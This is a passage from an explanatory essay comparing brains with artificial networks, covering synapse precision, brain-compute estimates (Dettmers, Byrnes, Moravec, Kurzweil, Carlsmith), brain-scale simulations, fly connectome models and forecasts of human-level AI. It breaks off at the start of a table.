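Much of the imitation network also doesn't store anything the neuron has learned. According to Beniaguev and colleagues, learning changes only the input layer, which represents the synapses. The hidden layers represent the fixed behavior of that type of neuron, so millions of neurons of the same type could share one copy of them, much as an image network uses one filter across a whole picture. A complicated neuron would then require more computation but hardly any more storage.

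A better test of whether complicated neurons are useful is to build machines from more neuron-like parts and see what they can do. Spieler and colleagues tested a single leaky-memory unit with 150 memory values and about 100,000 parameters. It had to say whether a path connects two dots in an image of more than 16,000 pixels, which it received one pixel at a time. It was right 77 percent of the time, while a standard transformer failed to learn the task. But two networks designed for long sequences, with many layers and about 600,000 parameters, scored 88 and 98 percent. On an image-classification task, the single unit scored 50 percent and the two networks scored 87 and 90. A richer unit is clearly good at handling long sequences, but engineers can get the same benefit in other ways.

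Some of the neuron's complexity probably matters for learning. Richard Morris and colleagues showed in 1986 that rats with blocked NMDA receptors had trouble learning where a platform was hidden in a pool. But NMDA receptors also help trigger lasting changes in synapses, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the trouble came from simpler dendrites. The imitation studies don't answer this either, because the simulated neuron didn't learn during them.

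### Synapses and parameters

A synapse's strength, like a parameter, can take only a limited number of distinguishable values. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that number in 2015 from electron-microscope images of a rat's hippocampus, a region important for memory. They looked for places where one axon, the fiber that carries a neuron's output, formed two synapses on the same dendrite. Because both synapses had received the same spikes and sat on the same cell, any difference in size indicated how imprecisely the neuron sets a synapse's strength. The pairs were nearly identical, although sizes across the whole sample varied about 60-fold. Bartol and colleagues calculated that this range contains 26 distinguishable sizes, equivalent to 4.7 bits of information per synapse.

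Later work from the same group revised the figure. In 2024 Mohammad Samavat and colleagues used a different statistical method on synapses from the same region and found 24 sizes and 4.1 to 4.6 bits. Synapses in another part of the hippocampus are less precise. Cailey Bromer and colleagues reported 2.7 bits there in 2018, and 3.7 bits after strong stimulation. All these estimates rest on small samples and use size as a stand-in for strength.

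At 4.7 bits each, 100 trillion synapses could hold about 59 terabytes. Bartol's figure of 4.7 bits is based on the number of settings that a synapse has, so it corresponds to a parameter's precision. By that measure, a synapse is about as precise as a parameter in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which takes up 4.4 bits. The brain may use much less than 4.7 bits per synapse for memory, so the figure isn't comparable to the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues measured in language models, which is the amount of information that a model actually stored.

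A synapse's location can also carry information. In a standard artificial layer, every unit connects to every unit in the layer before it, so the wiring stores nothing the network has learned. A biological neuron connects to only some of the neurons within reach. If it had 1,000 equally likely partners for a new synapse, the choice among them could record up to 10 bits, more than the synapse's strength does.

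A parameter's greatest advantage is that software can copy it exactly. A company can load the same trillion numbers onto thousands of machines, let each copy learn from different data, and combine the changes so that every copy benefits from all the data. Nobody can copy the strengths of a person's synapses into another brain, where they would be useless anyway because the neurons and wiring are different. Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern neural-network research, introduced the term "mortal computation" in 2022 for systems whose knowledge dies with their hardware. People instead pass on most of what they know through language. Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared 17 languages in 2019 and found that speech conveys about 39 bits per second.

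### Opposite conclusions from the same gap

The brain has far more synapses than any published language model has parameters. In *Physical Foundation Models*, Wright, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that because of this gap, and because biological neurons behave in more complex ways than artificial ones, human-level intelligence may require 10<sup>15</sup> parameters, or even 10<sup>18</sup> or 10<sup>21</sup>. They present this as a hypothesis and say they don't know whether future AI will need such large models.

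A model with 10<sup>18</sup> parameters would fill an exabyte of memory at 8 bits per parameter, and reading it once over a connection that carries a trillion bits per second would take about 90 days. To run models this large, Wright and colleagues suggest building a trained network permanently into a physical material, such as a block of glass whose fine structure bends light to carry out the network's computation.

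The range from 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> is close to what the imitation studies imply. The simulated pyramidal neuron had 1,278 input channels. The smallest network in the table above uses about 6 parameters for each channel, and the largest uses about 7,800. Multiplying these ratios by 100 trillion synapses gives 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> parameters. The higher figure comes from an inefficient imitation, and both apply only if a machine has to reproduce what each neuron does.

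Hinton drew the opposite conclusion in 2023. He said that the brain has 100 trillion connections and a language model has at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person. He suggested that artificial networks may therefore have a better learning algorithm than the brain, which lets them store more knowledge in each connection. If a model held a hundred times the knowledge in a hundredth of the connections, it would store 10,000 times as much per connection.

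That ratio reflects what each system has had the chance to learn as well as how well it learns. A person would need about 190,000 years to read DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training text without a break. A person who lives to 80 has about 40,000 synapses for every second of life, while the model was trained on about 20 tokens for every parameter. A learner with so many connections and so little experience needs to learn a lot from each example, which people still do well, but it doesn't need to store much in each connection. Much of the brain also handles sight, movement and the body, none of which counts toward general knowledge.

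Hinton's comparison shows that a machine with far fewer connections than a brain can know more facts than a person. This counts against treating the brain's synapse count as the minimum a machine needs to match a person's knowledge. The comparison doesn't show how many parameters would be enough for a machine to do everything a person can.

### Dettmers's estimate and Byrnes's reply

The complexity of neurons can also be used against the singularity itself. In 2015 Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, argued in a blog post that Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power was far too low because it left out what happens inside neurons. Dettmers compared a single neuron to an entire convolutional network and arrived at 1.075 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for the brain. The figure is the product of these numbers:

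| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| Neurons | 86 billion |
| Time steps per second | 200 |
| Synapses per neuron, each over 5 recent time steps | 10,000 × 5 |
| Dendritic branches per neuron, each over 5 recent time steps | 250 × 5 |

Dettmers called this a lower bound because it leaves out protein signaling, changes in gene activity and the brain's non-neuronal cells, among other things. The fastest supercomputer of the time reached 0.58 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s on a benchmark meant to resemble practical work, so speed would have to double 21 times to reach the lower bound. That would happen in 2053 if speed doubled every 1.8 years, or in 2078 if it doubled every three years. Dettmers thought even 2078 was probably too early and concluded that a singularity this century was unlikely.

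Byrnes replied in 2021, disputing the estimate for the brain but not the forecast for hardware. He first objected to multiplying synapses by branches. This counts a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch, even though most synapses aren't on any given branch. A simulation could instead process each synapse once, sum the results for each branch, and then combine the branches. That takes about 10,000 + 250 steps instead of 10,000 × 250, or about 240 times fewer.

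Next, Byrnes questioned the two factors of 5 for recent time steps. A simulation can store the neuron's current state and update it at each step, so it doesn't need to combine every recent moment with every other. This removes most of the combined factor of 25. Finally, most synapses have received no spike in the previous few hundred milliseconds, which reduces the computation by roughly another factor of 10. Byrnes put the total reduction at a factor of about 50,000, but asked readers not to treat the remainder as his estimate of what the brain does.

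The leaky-memory model, published two years later, supports the first two objections because it works in both ways Byrnes proposed. At two operations per parameter and 1,000 updates per second, the smallest version in the table needs about 16 million operations per second. Dettmers's formula gives 12.5 billion per neuron. The model has about an eighth as many inputs as Dettmers assumed, but even if its operations rose in proportion to its inputs, the formula's estimate would still be about 100 times too high. This calculation doesn't test how much inactive synapses reduce the computation.

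Dettmers's figures also conflict with one another. The same post gives the adult brain about 10 trillion synapses, or 116 per neuron on average, while the formula uses 10,000 per neuron. Using 116 would reduce the result 86-fold, before accounting for any of Byrnes's objections. But 10 trillion is probably too low, since most estimates are around 100 trillion or more.

The predicted dates are very sensitive to these assumptions. A factor of 50,000 is between 15 and 16 doublings, so at three years per doubling, it moves Dettmers's date from 2078 to about 2031.

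The two also disagree about the biology the formula leaves out. Dettmers called it arrogant to expect better algorithms than the brain's. Evolution has optimized brains for hundreds of millions of years, under strong pressure to save energy, and they contain hundreds of specialized neuron types. Byrnes answered that a complicated mechanism can do a simple job. The neural circuits that generate rhythms have puzzled neuroscientists for generations, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code, *y* = sin(ω*t*).

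Byrnes also pointed out that people can learn rocket engineering, even though nothing like it existed when the brain evolved. The brain's method of learning must therefore rely on very general assumptions, such as that patterns tend to recur. Byrnes doubts that such a method could be impossibly intricate, but what a person learns with it can be as intricate as the world requires. Byrnes called this part of the reply a clash of intuitions, not a rigorous argument. Still, Dettmers's point about evolution is weaker than it looks, because evolution optimized brains made of slow, energy-saving cells, and the best design for those needn't be the best for fast electronic chips.

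In December 2025 Byrnes added a note to the reply. He wrote that he no longer endorsed many details of its first section, on how much computation brain-like algorithms need, but was more confident than ever in the criticism of Dettmers's estimate.

Other forecasters still use high figures. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimate the brain's computation at 10<sup>20</sup> to 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s. Joseph Carlsmith, in a report for Open Philanthropy, considered it more likely than not that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain.

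Dettmers has shifted his own case from neurons to hardware. In a forum comment about five years after the original post, tim_dettmers wrote that human-level AI would be "physically impossible with classical computers", because of heat, the speed of light and the size of atoms. His *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, from December 2025, argues that chips have almost stopped improving and that moving data now takes more resources than computing with it. Yet Dettmers doesn't think machines have to match the brain to be useful. A month later, Dettmers (2026) advised readers to let AI agents write more than 90 percent of their code and text.

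## Does a machine with as many neurons as a brain work like a brain?

The premise that equal neuron counts mean equal ability contains two claims, that any machine with as many neurons as a brain will match it and that no machine with fewer can. Engineers have tested the first claim, mostly without intending to, by running simulations with as many model neurons as a cat or a person has.

### Simulations at the scale of a brain

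Eugene Izhikevich, a mathematician who models neurons, finished a human-scale brain simulation in October 2005. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, which reproduces his own account, reports that the model had 100 billion neurons and almost 1,000 trillion synapses, arranged like the mammalian cortex and the thalamus, a structure that relays signals to and from the cortex. Simulating one second took 50 days on 27 processors, so the model ran about 4.3 million times slower than a brain.

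The network had as many neurons as a human brain, but it produced only alpha and gamma rhythms, which also appear in recordings from living brains, and clusters of neurons that moved between active and quiet states. It could not learn, because this version had no plasticity, the ability of synapses to change with experience, according to *Large brain simulations*. Its individual neurons did respond to stimuli realistically. Izhikevich said in Xconomy's *Reverse Engineering the Mind with Brain Corp. CEO Eugene Izhikevich* (2013) that an expert couldn't tell his model neuron's response to a stimulus from a real neuron's.

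IBM's 2009 simulation did include plasticity. It had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.6 trillion synapses, more than a cat's cortex, and its wiring followed statistics from studies of cat cortex (Modha, 2009, *Archives for 2009*). It ran on 147,456 processors, 100 to 1,000 times slower than real time. When Dharmendra Modha's team stimulated it with the shape of the IBM logo, activity spread through the layers in a pattern much like those recorded in real brains. Modha pointed out that the model was not learning the logo, and that "the cat (-scale simulation) does not chase the rat." He wrote that neuroscientists did not yet know how to wire up a system that thinks.

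Some journalists treated the count as a measure of ability anyway. Discover's *IBM's Billion Neuron Simulation Can Match a Cat's Brainpower* credited the simulation with more brainpower than a cat. But Modha had said before the announcement that it was functionally less powerful than a cat's brain, according to The Kurzweil Library's *IBM Cat Brain Simulation Dismissed as ‘Hoax’ by Rival Scientist* (2009).

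The neuroscientist Henry Markram, who led the rival Blue Brain project in Switzerland, called the announcement a scam and a hoax in a letter to IBM's chief technology officer, according to eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*. In the full letter, which jbenet (2012) reposted online, Markram also objected that IBM's neurons were single points with no branches or detailed ion channels, that its synapses were trivial, and that several existing programs could run the same network on a large enough computer. He said the result was less complex than an ant's brain.

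Markram was right that a billion simple units don't make a cat, but IBM had not said they did. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that Modha kept correcting reporters who left out the word "scale", and that the work had won a prize for computing, not neuroscience. Markram also assumed that the model fell short because its neurons lacked internal detail. In 2015 his project published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons with branches and ion channels. It reproduced several firing patterns from living animals, but a small block of cortex without a body can't show whether such detail would produce intelligent behavior. In a 2009 lecture, Markram had promised a simulated human brain within ten years, according to Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, but nobody has built one that behaves like a person. The neuroscientist Jim Olds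 told IEEE Spectrum that the field lacked a theory of which parts a model has to include. Without one, neither Markram nor IBM could say how much detail is enough.

Later simulations came closer to human counts or exceeded them. In 2012, IBM tested a computer design at the scale of a human brain by running 530 billion model neurons and 137 trillion synapses. Modha (2012), in *1014*, wrote that this was not a biologically realistic simulation of a human brain. A year later, researchers used Japan's K computer to simulate 1.73 billion neurons, and each simulated second took 40 minutes, according to Futurism's *For One Second a Supercomputer Mimicked the Human Brain*.

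| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Speed relative to real time | What it produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Izhikevich, 2005 | 100 billion | Almost 1,000 trillion | 4.3 million times slower | Brain-like rhythms |
| IBM "cat-scale", 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | 100 to 1,000 times slower | Rhythms and spreading waves of activity |
| IBM, 2012 | 530 billion | 137 trillion | 1,542 times slower | Sustained activity |
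| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 times slower | Activity in a test network |
| Fugaku mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | About 32 times slower | Activity in detailed model neurons |
| CerebroSim, 2026 | 86 billion | 100 trillion | No figure published | Normal and epileptic firing patterns |

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a brain with the standard human numbers of neurons and synapses. The researchers ran it on 18,432 nodes of LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. They divided the brain into 19,968 blocks and gave each block neurons in proportion to the gray matter that a brain scan showed there. They used scans of nerve fibers to set the probability that a neuron in one block connects to neurons in another. The program then drew the individual synapses, with their strengths and delays, at random.

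A table of connection probabilities between 19,968 blocks has at most about 400 million entries, so each entry stands for about 250,000 synapses on average. Below the scale of a block, none of the wiring reflects a person's experience. The synapses also never change, so the program can recreate a neuron's synapses from a random seed whenever the neuron fires, instead of storing them. Such a network has very low Kolmogorov complexity for its size, much like an untrained artificial network.

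Feng and colleagues built CerebroSim to study brain disorders. They compare the firing of 5,638 of its neurons in a normal and an epileptic version of the model. They report a mismatch between the output of such simulations and the signals in brain scans, and they don't claim that the model perceives or thinks.

### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic computers use chips designed around spiking neurons, so they can simulate these neurons much faster than ordinary processors can. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, holds up to 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. According to Intel, it can run all of them 20 times faster than real time. Intel compares its neuron count to that of an owl's brain, but uses the machine for research on efficient AI and optimization, and nobody has made it reproduce an owl's behavior.

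Darwin Monkey, which Zhejiang University and Zhejiang Lab unveiled in August 2025, is larger. *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) describes it as simulating billions of neurons on about as much power as a household uses. Its builders announced more than 2 billion neurons, about a third as many as a rhesus macaque has, and more than 100 billion synapses, or only about 50 per neuron. In its best-known demonstration, the machine solved mathematics problems and wrote text by running a language model from DeepSeek. Those abilities came from the model's training, and the same model has them on ordinary chips.

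The German company Sparxity, formerly SpiNNcloud, makes such machines and has started to sell them for other purposes. In 2026 it installed a 656,640-core system at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre. In *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich*, Peddie (2026) reports that the company is expanding from neuromorphic computing into running AI models, and that it advertises faster equation solving and lower energy use.

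### What wiring adds

The wiring in all of these networks is random, statistical or designed for another purpose. The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a tiny nervous system with a known wiring diagram. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the diagram in 1986, after tracing the worm's 302 neurons and several thousand synapses through electron-microscope images. A laptop can easily simulate 302 neurons, so hardware has not been the obstacle since then.

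The diagram, or connectome, shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly, and often not whether a synapse excites or inhibits. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time with light and recorded how others responded. The responses differed from the predictions of models based on anatomy, partly because neurons also influence one another through chemicals that travel outside the synapses. In 2024 Mengdi Zhao and colleagues placed a model of 136 worm neurons in a simulated body. It zigzagged toward food as a worm does, but the researchers had first adjusted its connection strengths to match recordings of real neural activity. No simulation yet combines measured connection strengths, chemical signals and learning, such as a worm's ability to avoid bacteria that once made it ill.

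Models of the fruit fly have done better. In 2009 IEEE Spectrum remarked that nobody could simulate even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Philip Shiu and colleagues did roughly that in 2024 with FlyWire, a complete connectome of a fly's brain. As Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, their model was simple. Every neuron was an integrate-and-fire neuron with the same settings. The strength of each connection was its number of synapses times one constant for the whole brain, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition.

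When Shiu's team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity reached the motor neuron that extends the fly's mouthpart. The team also used the model to predict which other neurons would trigger feeding, then tested those predictions by activating the neurons in living flies with light. They used the model to trace the circuit for cleaning the antennae as well. More than 90 percent of the predictions the team could check were correct.

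CerebroSim has more than 600,000 times as many neurons as this fly model, and both use simple integrate-and-fire neurons. But only the fly model predicts what an animal will do, because its connections come from a real animal. This is good evidence that wiring matters more than neuron count, at least for reflexes. This may be less true for mammals. Mineault points out that wiring varies little between flies and drives much of what a fly's brain does, while learning has a larger role in the mammalian cortex.

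In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, showed a simulated fly that walks and grooms itself in a virtual world. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) attributes every movement to a replica of 139,255 neurons. But FlyWire doesn't include the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which coordinates the legs, so other software must have turned the brain's signals into steps. The model also has no plasticity, so the simulated fly can't remember anything.

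The next connectome, MaleCNS, filled that gap by covering a male fly's nerve cord as well as its brain. It has about 166,700 neurons, according to *Fruit fly brain AI is real* (Popular AI, 2026). Soon after its release in September 2026, programmers used it to play video games, including Doom and Super Mario 64, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault examined the demonstrations with available code and found that most didn't run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on one song and hardly used its visual input. Other programmers had trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome or trained the connections themselves.

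A trained controller can get useful behavior out of many networks, including random ones, so playing Doom doesn't show that the fly's wiring contributed anything. To find out, a programmer could shuffle the connections without changing the number of neurons or synapses, then retrain the controller. If the shuffled network plays equally well, the skill came from the training.

Nobody has mapped all the neural connections in a mammal's brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A Stanford project plans to train a model of the human brain on recordings to be collected over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this will work and how useful it would be.

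### People with fewer neurons

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect one hemisphere of a child's brain to stop severe epileptic seizures. The child's cortex then has about 8 billion working neurons, roughly as many as a chimpanzee's is estimated to have, yet these children usually go on talking and learning. In 2019 Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had the operation as children. Their remaining hemispheres had the usual brain networks, and the connections between those networks were stronger than in other people.

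People with one hemisphere do have some impairments. In 2022, Michael Granovetter and colleagues tested 40 of them on recognizing words and faces. The patients were right more than 80 percent of the time, compared with more than 90 percent for people with whole brains. Many patients also have low intelligence scores, but the disease that led to the surgery explains much of that. In a 2004 study by Margaret Pulsifer and colleagues, 34 of 53 children scored within 15 IQ points of their score before surgery. The removed hemisphere was often working poorly by the time of surgery, so these cases don't show that a healthy person could do without one.

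A missing cerebellum reduces the total far more, because the cerebellum normally holds about 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. In 2015 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who was born without one. She did not speak clearly until she was six or walk unaided until she was seven, and at 24 her gait was still unsteady and her speech slightly slurred. Even so, she was married with a child and had at most a mild mental impairment. If the rest of her brain was typical, she had about 17 billion neurons, fewer than a chimpanzee's 28 billion.

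A complexity diagram that puts the human level at 86 billion neurons would place her below the apes. People who count only cortical neurons can easily explain her case, since her cortex was present, but they have more trouble explaining people with one hemisphere. Both conditions began early in life, when the rest of the brain could still adapt. Adults who suddenly lose the same tissue to a stroke are left with as many neurons but usually do much worse, so what the remaining neurons have learned to do matters as well as their number.

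A more famous case is weaker evidence because nobody knows how many neurons the man had lost. In 2007 Lionel Feuillet and colleagues reported on a French civil servant with an IQ of 75 whose skull was mostly full of fluid. The fluid had built up slowly and pressed his brain tissue into a thin layer against the skull, but news reports described him as missing most of his brain.

### Machines with unlike parts

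Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess without an artificial neural network. It examined about 200 million positions per second, using a search program and rules written by its engineers and chess advisers. Its size on a network-size chart would be zero. A machine therefore does not need artificial neurons to play chess at the highest level, though Deep Blue could do nothing else.

Language models are a better test because they have a wide range of skills. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model solves olympiad qualifying problems that few people can, with less than 1 percent as many parameters as a human brain has synapses. Difficult reasoning, like factual knowledge, therefore does not require matching the brain's synapse count, though other abilities, such as moving a body through an unfamiliar kitchen, may need a larger machine.

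### Four meanings of "equivalent"

People who call a machine equivalent to a brain may mean any of four things.

| Kind of equivalence | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Equal count | The number of neurons, and perhaps of synapses |
| Equal wiring | Which neuron connects to which |
| Equal dynamics | How activity changes over time, given the same input |
| Functional equivalence | The outputs, given the same inputs |

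A machine with as many neurons as a brain can still be wired differently. Ten neurons have 90 possible one-way connections, since each can connect to nine others. A network with 20 of those connections can be wired in about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> ways. For a brain the number is too large to write out, and almost all of those arrangements would be useless.

Networks with the same number of neurons can have different dynamics, as CerebroSim's normal and epileptic versions do. Even networks with the same wiring can behave differently, depending on their synapses. Suppose two neurons connect to each other. If both synapses are strong and excitatory, a single spike can keep the neurons triggering each other indefinitely, but if both are inhibitory, whichever neuron fires first suppresses the other.

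In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system. They took the wiring from a connectome and trained the unknown connection strengths and time constants until the network could detect motion. Its predictions agreed with 26 earlier studies. But in some of the 50 versions they trained with identical wiring, one type of motion-sensing cell responded most strongly to motion in the opposite direction from the real cell.

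The gap may be even wider in living brains. Worden (2025), in *Multi-State Neurons*, proposes that chemical messengers inside a neuron switch some of its synapses off for seconds or minutes, so that the same wiring can work as many networks. Worden offers no new experimental evidence, but the crab's stomach circuit shows that chemicals can change what fixed wiring does.

Functional equivalence doesn't follow from neuron count, since CerebroSim has as many neurons as a person and can't answer a question. Functional equivalence also doesn't require any of the other three. A pocket calculator and a careful student give the same answers to the same sums, although they have no parts in common. A machine that copied all of a brain's dynamics and had the same connections to a body would be functionally equivalent to the brain, but this is the most demanding way to achieve it.

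### The count as a hardware requirement

Defenders of the charts can accept all of this, because Kurzweil and Moravec both expected that someone would still have to supply the software. On their view, the count gives only a rough estimate of how large a computer the job needs.

The estimate, based on counts of neurons and synapses, has given a fairly good idea of the computer a simulation needs. Modha's team calculated in 2009 that running a human-scale model of the cortex in real time would need about 4 petabytes of memory and more than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. The nodes that ran CerebroSim have 10.6 petabytes of memory and a peak speed of 2.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. The simulation sustained only about 1 percent of that speed, largely because such programs spend much of their time moving spikes and fetching synapses from memory. Counting operations alone would therefore have been misleading.

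Size also limited language models. They are trained to predict the next token, a method that would have achieved little on the computers of the 1980s and produced broadly capable models only after networks had grown to billions of parameters. So a machine can be too small for a method, and better hardware can make that method worth trying. But the threshold was far below the brain's 100 trillion synapses, and nobody could have predicted it from the synapse count.

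The brain's neuron count is a reasonable starting point for estimating the hardware needed by a machine that copies the brain neuron by neuron, though it is very uncertain how much of each neuron the copy has to include. A machine that works in another way may need much less, and its designers can't learn how much less from the brain.

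## Can comparisons with the brain date human-level machines?

To get a date from the brain's size, a forecaster needs two estimates, one of the computing power that would match a brain and one of how fast computing power grows. Moravec and Kurzweil worked mainly from these. Later forecasters added the computation needed for training, which is far more than a finished model needs to run. Enough time has now passed to check many of their figures.

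### Moravec's retina

In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. About a million fibers run from the human retina to the brain, and each signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images per second, and a vision program needed about 100 instructions for each signal, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina and so estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second.

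The factor of 100,000 is the weak point. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he scaled by the number of neurons in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and got 10<sup>13</sup>, a tenth of the later figure. He switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain has 86 billion by the modern count, so scaling by neurons gives a little under 10<sup>12</sup>.

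In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually optimized. He instead estimated the number of spikes passing between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10<sup>16</sup> per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that evolution can build two small neurons or one twice as large with the same resources, so it should maximize computation per unit of volume, not per neuron.

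Even if Moravec was right about that, his volume figures are doubtful. He describes the retina as less than a centimeter square and half a millimeter thick, but a human retina covers about 11 square centimeters. If the retina has that area and is half a millimeter thick, the brain is only about 3,000 times as large. His estimate for the brain then falls to about 3 million MIPS, which is also his rating for Deep Blue with its chess chips.

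In 1997 a personal computer ran at a little over 100 MIPS, so it needed about 20 doublings to reach 100 million MIPS. According to Moravec, computing power had doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. The table shows when a personal computer would reach different estimates of the brain's computing power at each of those rates.

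| Estimate of the brain (operations per second) | Doubling every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> (retina scaled by modern neuron count) | 2010 | 2017 | 2024 |
| 10<sup>13</sup> (Moravec, 1988) | 2014 | 2022 | 2030 |
| 10<sup>14</sup> (Moravec, 1998) | 2017 | 2027 | 2037 |
| 10<sup>16</sup> (Sandberg's spike count) | 2024 | 2037 | 2050 |

The estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, yet all but one of the dates fall between 2010 and 2037. With yearly doubling, a thousandfold error in the estimate moves the date by only ten years. A roughly correct date is therefore weak evidence that the estimate of the brain was right. Similar dates from other hardware-based forecasts are also unsurprising. Bostrom (1998), for example, predicted in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of this century.

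Moravec's predicted dates changed a lot before they settled. In 1974 he thought an effort on the scale of the Apollo program could reach 10<sup>12</sup> operations per second in about ten years, by connecting a million of Intel's new single-chip computers. By the end of the 1970s he expected a supercomputer with enough power in about 20 years. In 1988 he predicted a $10,000 computer with enough power by 2020 or 2030. The dates slipped partly because he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power, and partly because he no longer expected anyone to pay for a large machine.

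### Kurzweil's dates

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gave 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second, which he expected $1,000 to buy by 2023. In *The Singularity Is Near*, he gave a range of 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>16</sup>. The lower figures came from scaling up models of small parts of the brain, such as the regions that locate sounds, and he used 10<sup>16</sup> to be cautious. He allowed several more years for software and predicted human-level AI by 2029.

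His date for the singularity, 2045, comes from a different calculation. He expected $1,000 to buy 10<sup>26</sup> calculations per second by the mid-2040s. At that price, spending a trillion dollars a year on computers would add 10<sup>35</sup> calculations per second each year. Ten billion human brains, at 10<sup>16</sup> each, total 10<sup>26</sup>, so each year's new machines would have a billion times their combined capacity.

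The calculation doesn't show why the singularity requires a factor of a billion. If Kurzweil had chosen a factor of a thousand, yearly doubling would have put the singularity in 2025, 20 years earlier. He has kept his dates for human-level AI and the singularity, but his description of 2045 has changed. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects AI to pass the human level by the end of this decade and people to connect their brains to it, expanding their intelligence a millionfold by 2045.

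*Singularity missed* (2024) tests the low end of Kurzweil's chart, where $1,000 buys the capacity of an insect brain in 2001. A bee can fly for miles through unfamiliar country, find a particular kind of flower and return to the hive. The essay argues that even military drones in Ukraine still needed remote control in 2024, so machines were at least 23 years behind the chart and human-like intelligence shouldn't arrive before the late 2040s.

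The bee is a fair objection to putting animals on the chart. But the new date assumes that machines acquire abilities in the same order as animals did, and they haven't. Animals could cross a field long before any of them could do algebra, whereas language models already solve mathematical problems that most people can't. Insect flight may be a harder engineering problem than the insect's position on the chart suggests.

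### The human neuron count in the 2050s

The mid-2010s chart that shows network sizes doubling every 2.4 years comes from *Deep Learning*, a widely used textbook by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016). They calculated that artificial networks wouldn't have as many neurons as the human brain until at least the 2050s, unless new technology allowed faster growth. They added that the real gap might be larger, because biological neurons may compute more complicated functions than artificial ones.

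The line on the textbook's chart reaches the human count of 86 billion neurons in 2056. Traced back from there, it passes through about 600,000 units in 2015 and 15 million in 2026. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 72 million units, nearly five times the line's value for 2026. If growth continued from there at the textbook's rate, the largest networks would reach the human count in about 2050. But between GPT-3 in 2020 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 2026, the count rose about 15-fold, doubling every year and a half. At that rate the date would be about 2042, though a rate drawn from two models is very uncertain.

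Changing what is counted shifts the projected date more than updating the growth rate does. At the textbook's doubling time, matching parameters with synapses gives a date of about 2040, while matching only active units with neurons gives about 2064.

*Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents*, notes that the large networks of 2022 had about 100 billion parameters, roughly the number of neurons in the brain. If human-level machines were expected when parameters matched neurons, the date would already have passed. This comparison is easy to make by accident, but it makes little sense because it matches connections with cells.

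Goodfellow and colleagues predicted how large neural networks would be, and so far their prediction has held up well. But it would have been a poor guide to ability. DeepSeek-V4-Pro can write programs and explain a proof, even though it has fewer than a thousandth as many units as the brain has neurons.

### How many operations does the brain's work require?

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) attempts to replace such counts with an estimate of computation. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods. He trusted the mechanistic method most, which estimates the computation needed to reproduce the signals that neurons send one another.

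The brain has 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses, and Carlsmith judged that an average neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> spikes cross synapses each second. If computing the effect of each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires adds a similar amount, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s for each of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. Carlsmith thought that learning would probably fit within the same range and that slower chemical signals would add little, but he called the evidence far from settled.

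| Method | Basis | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
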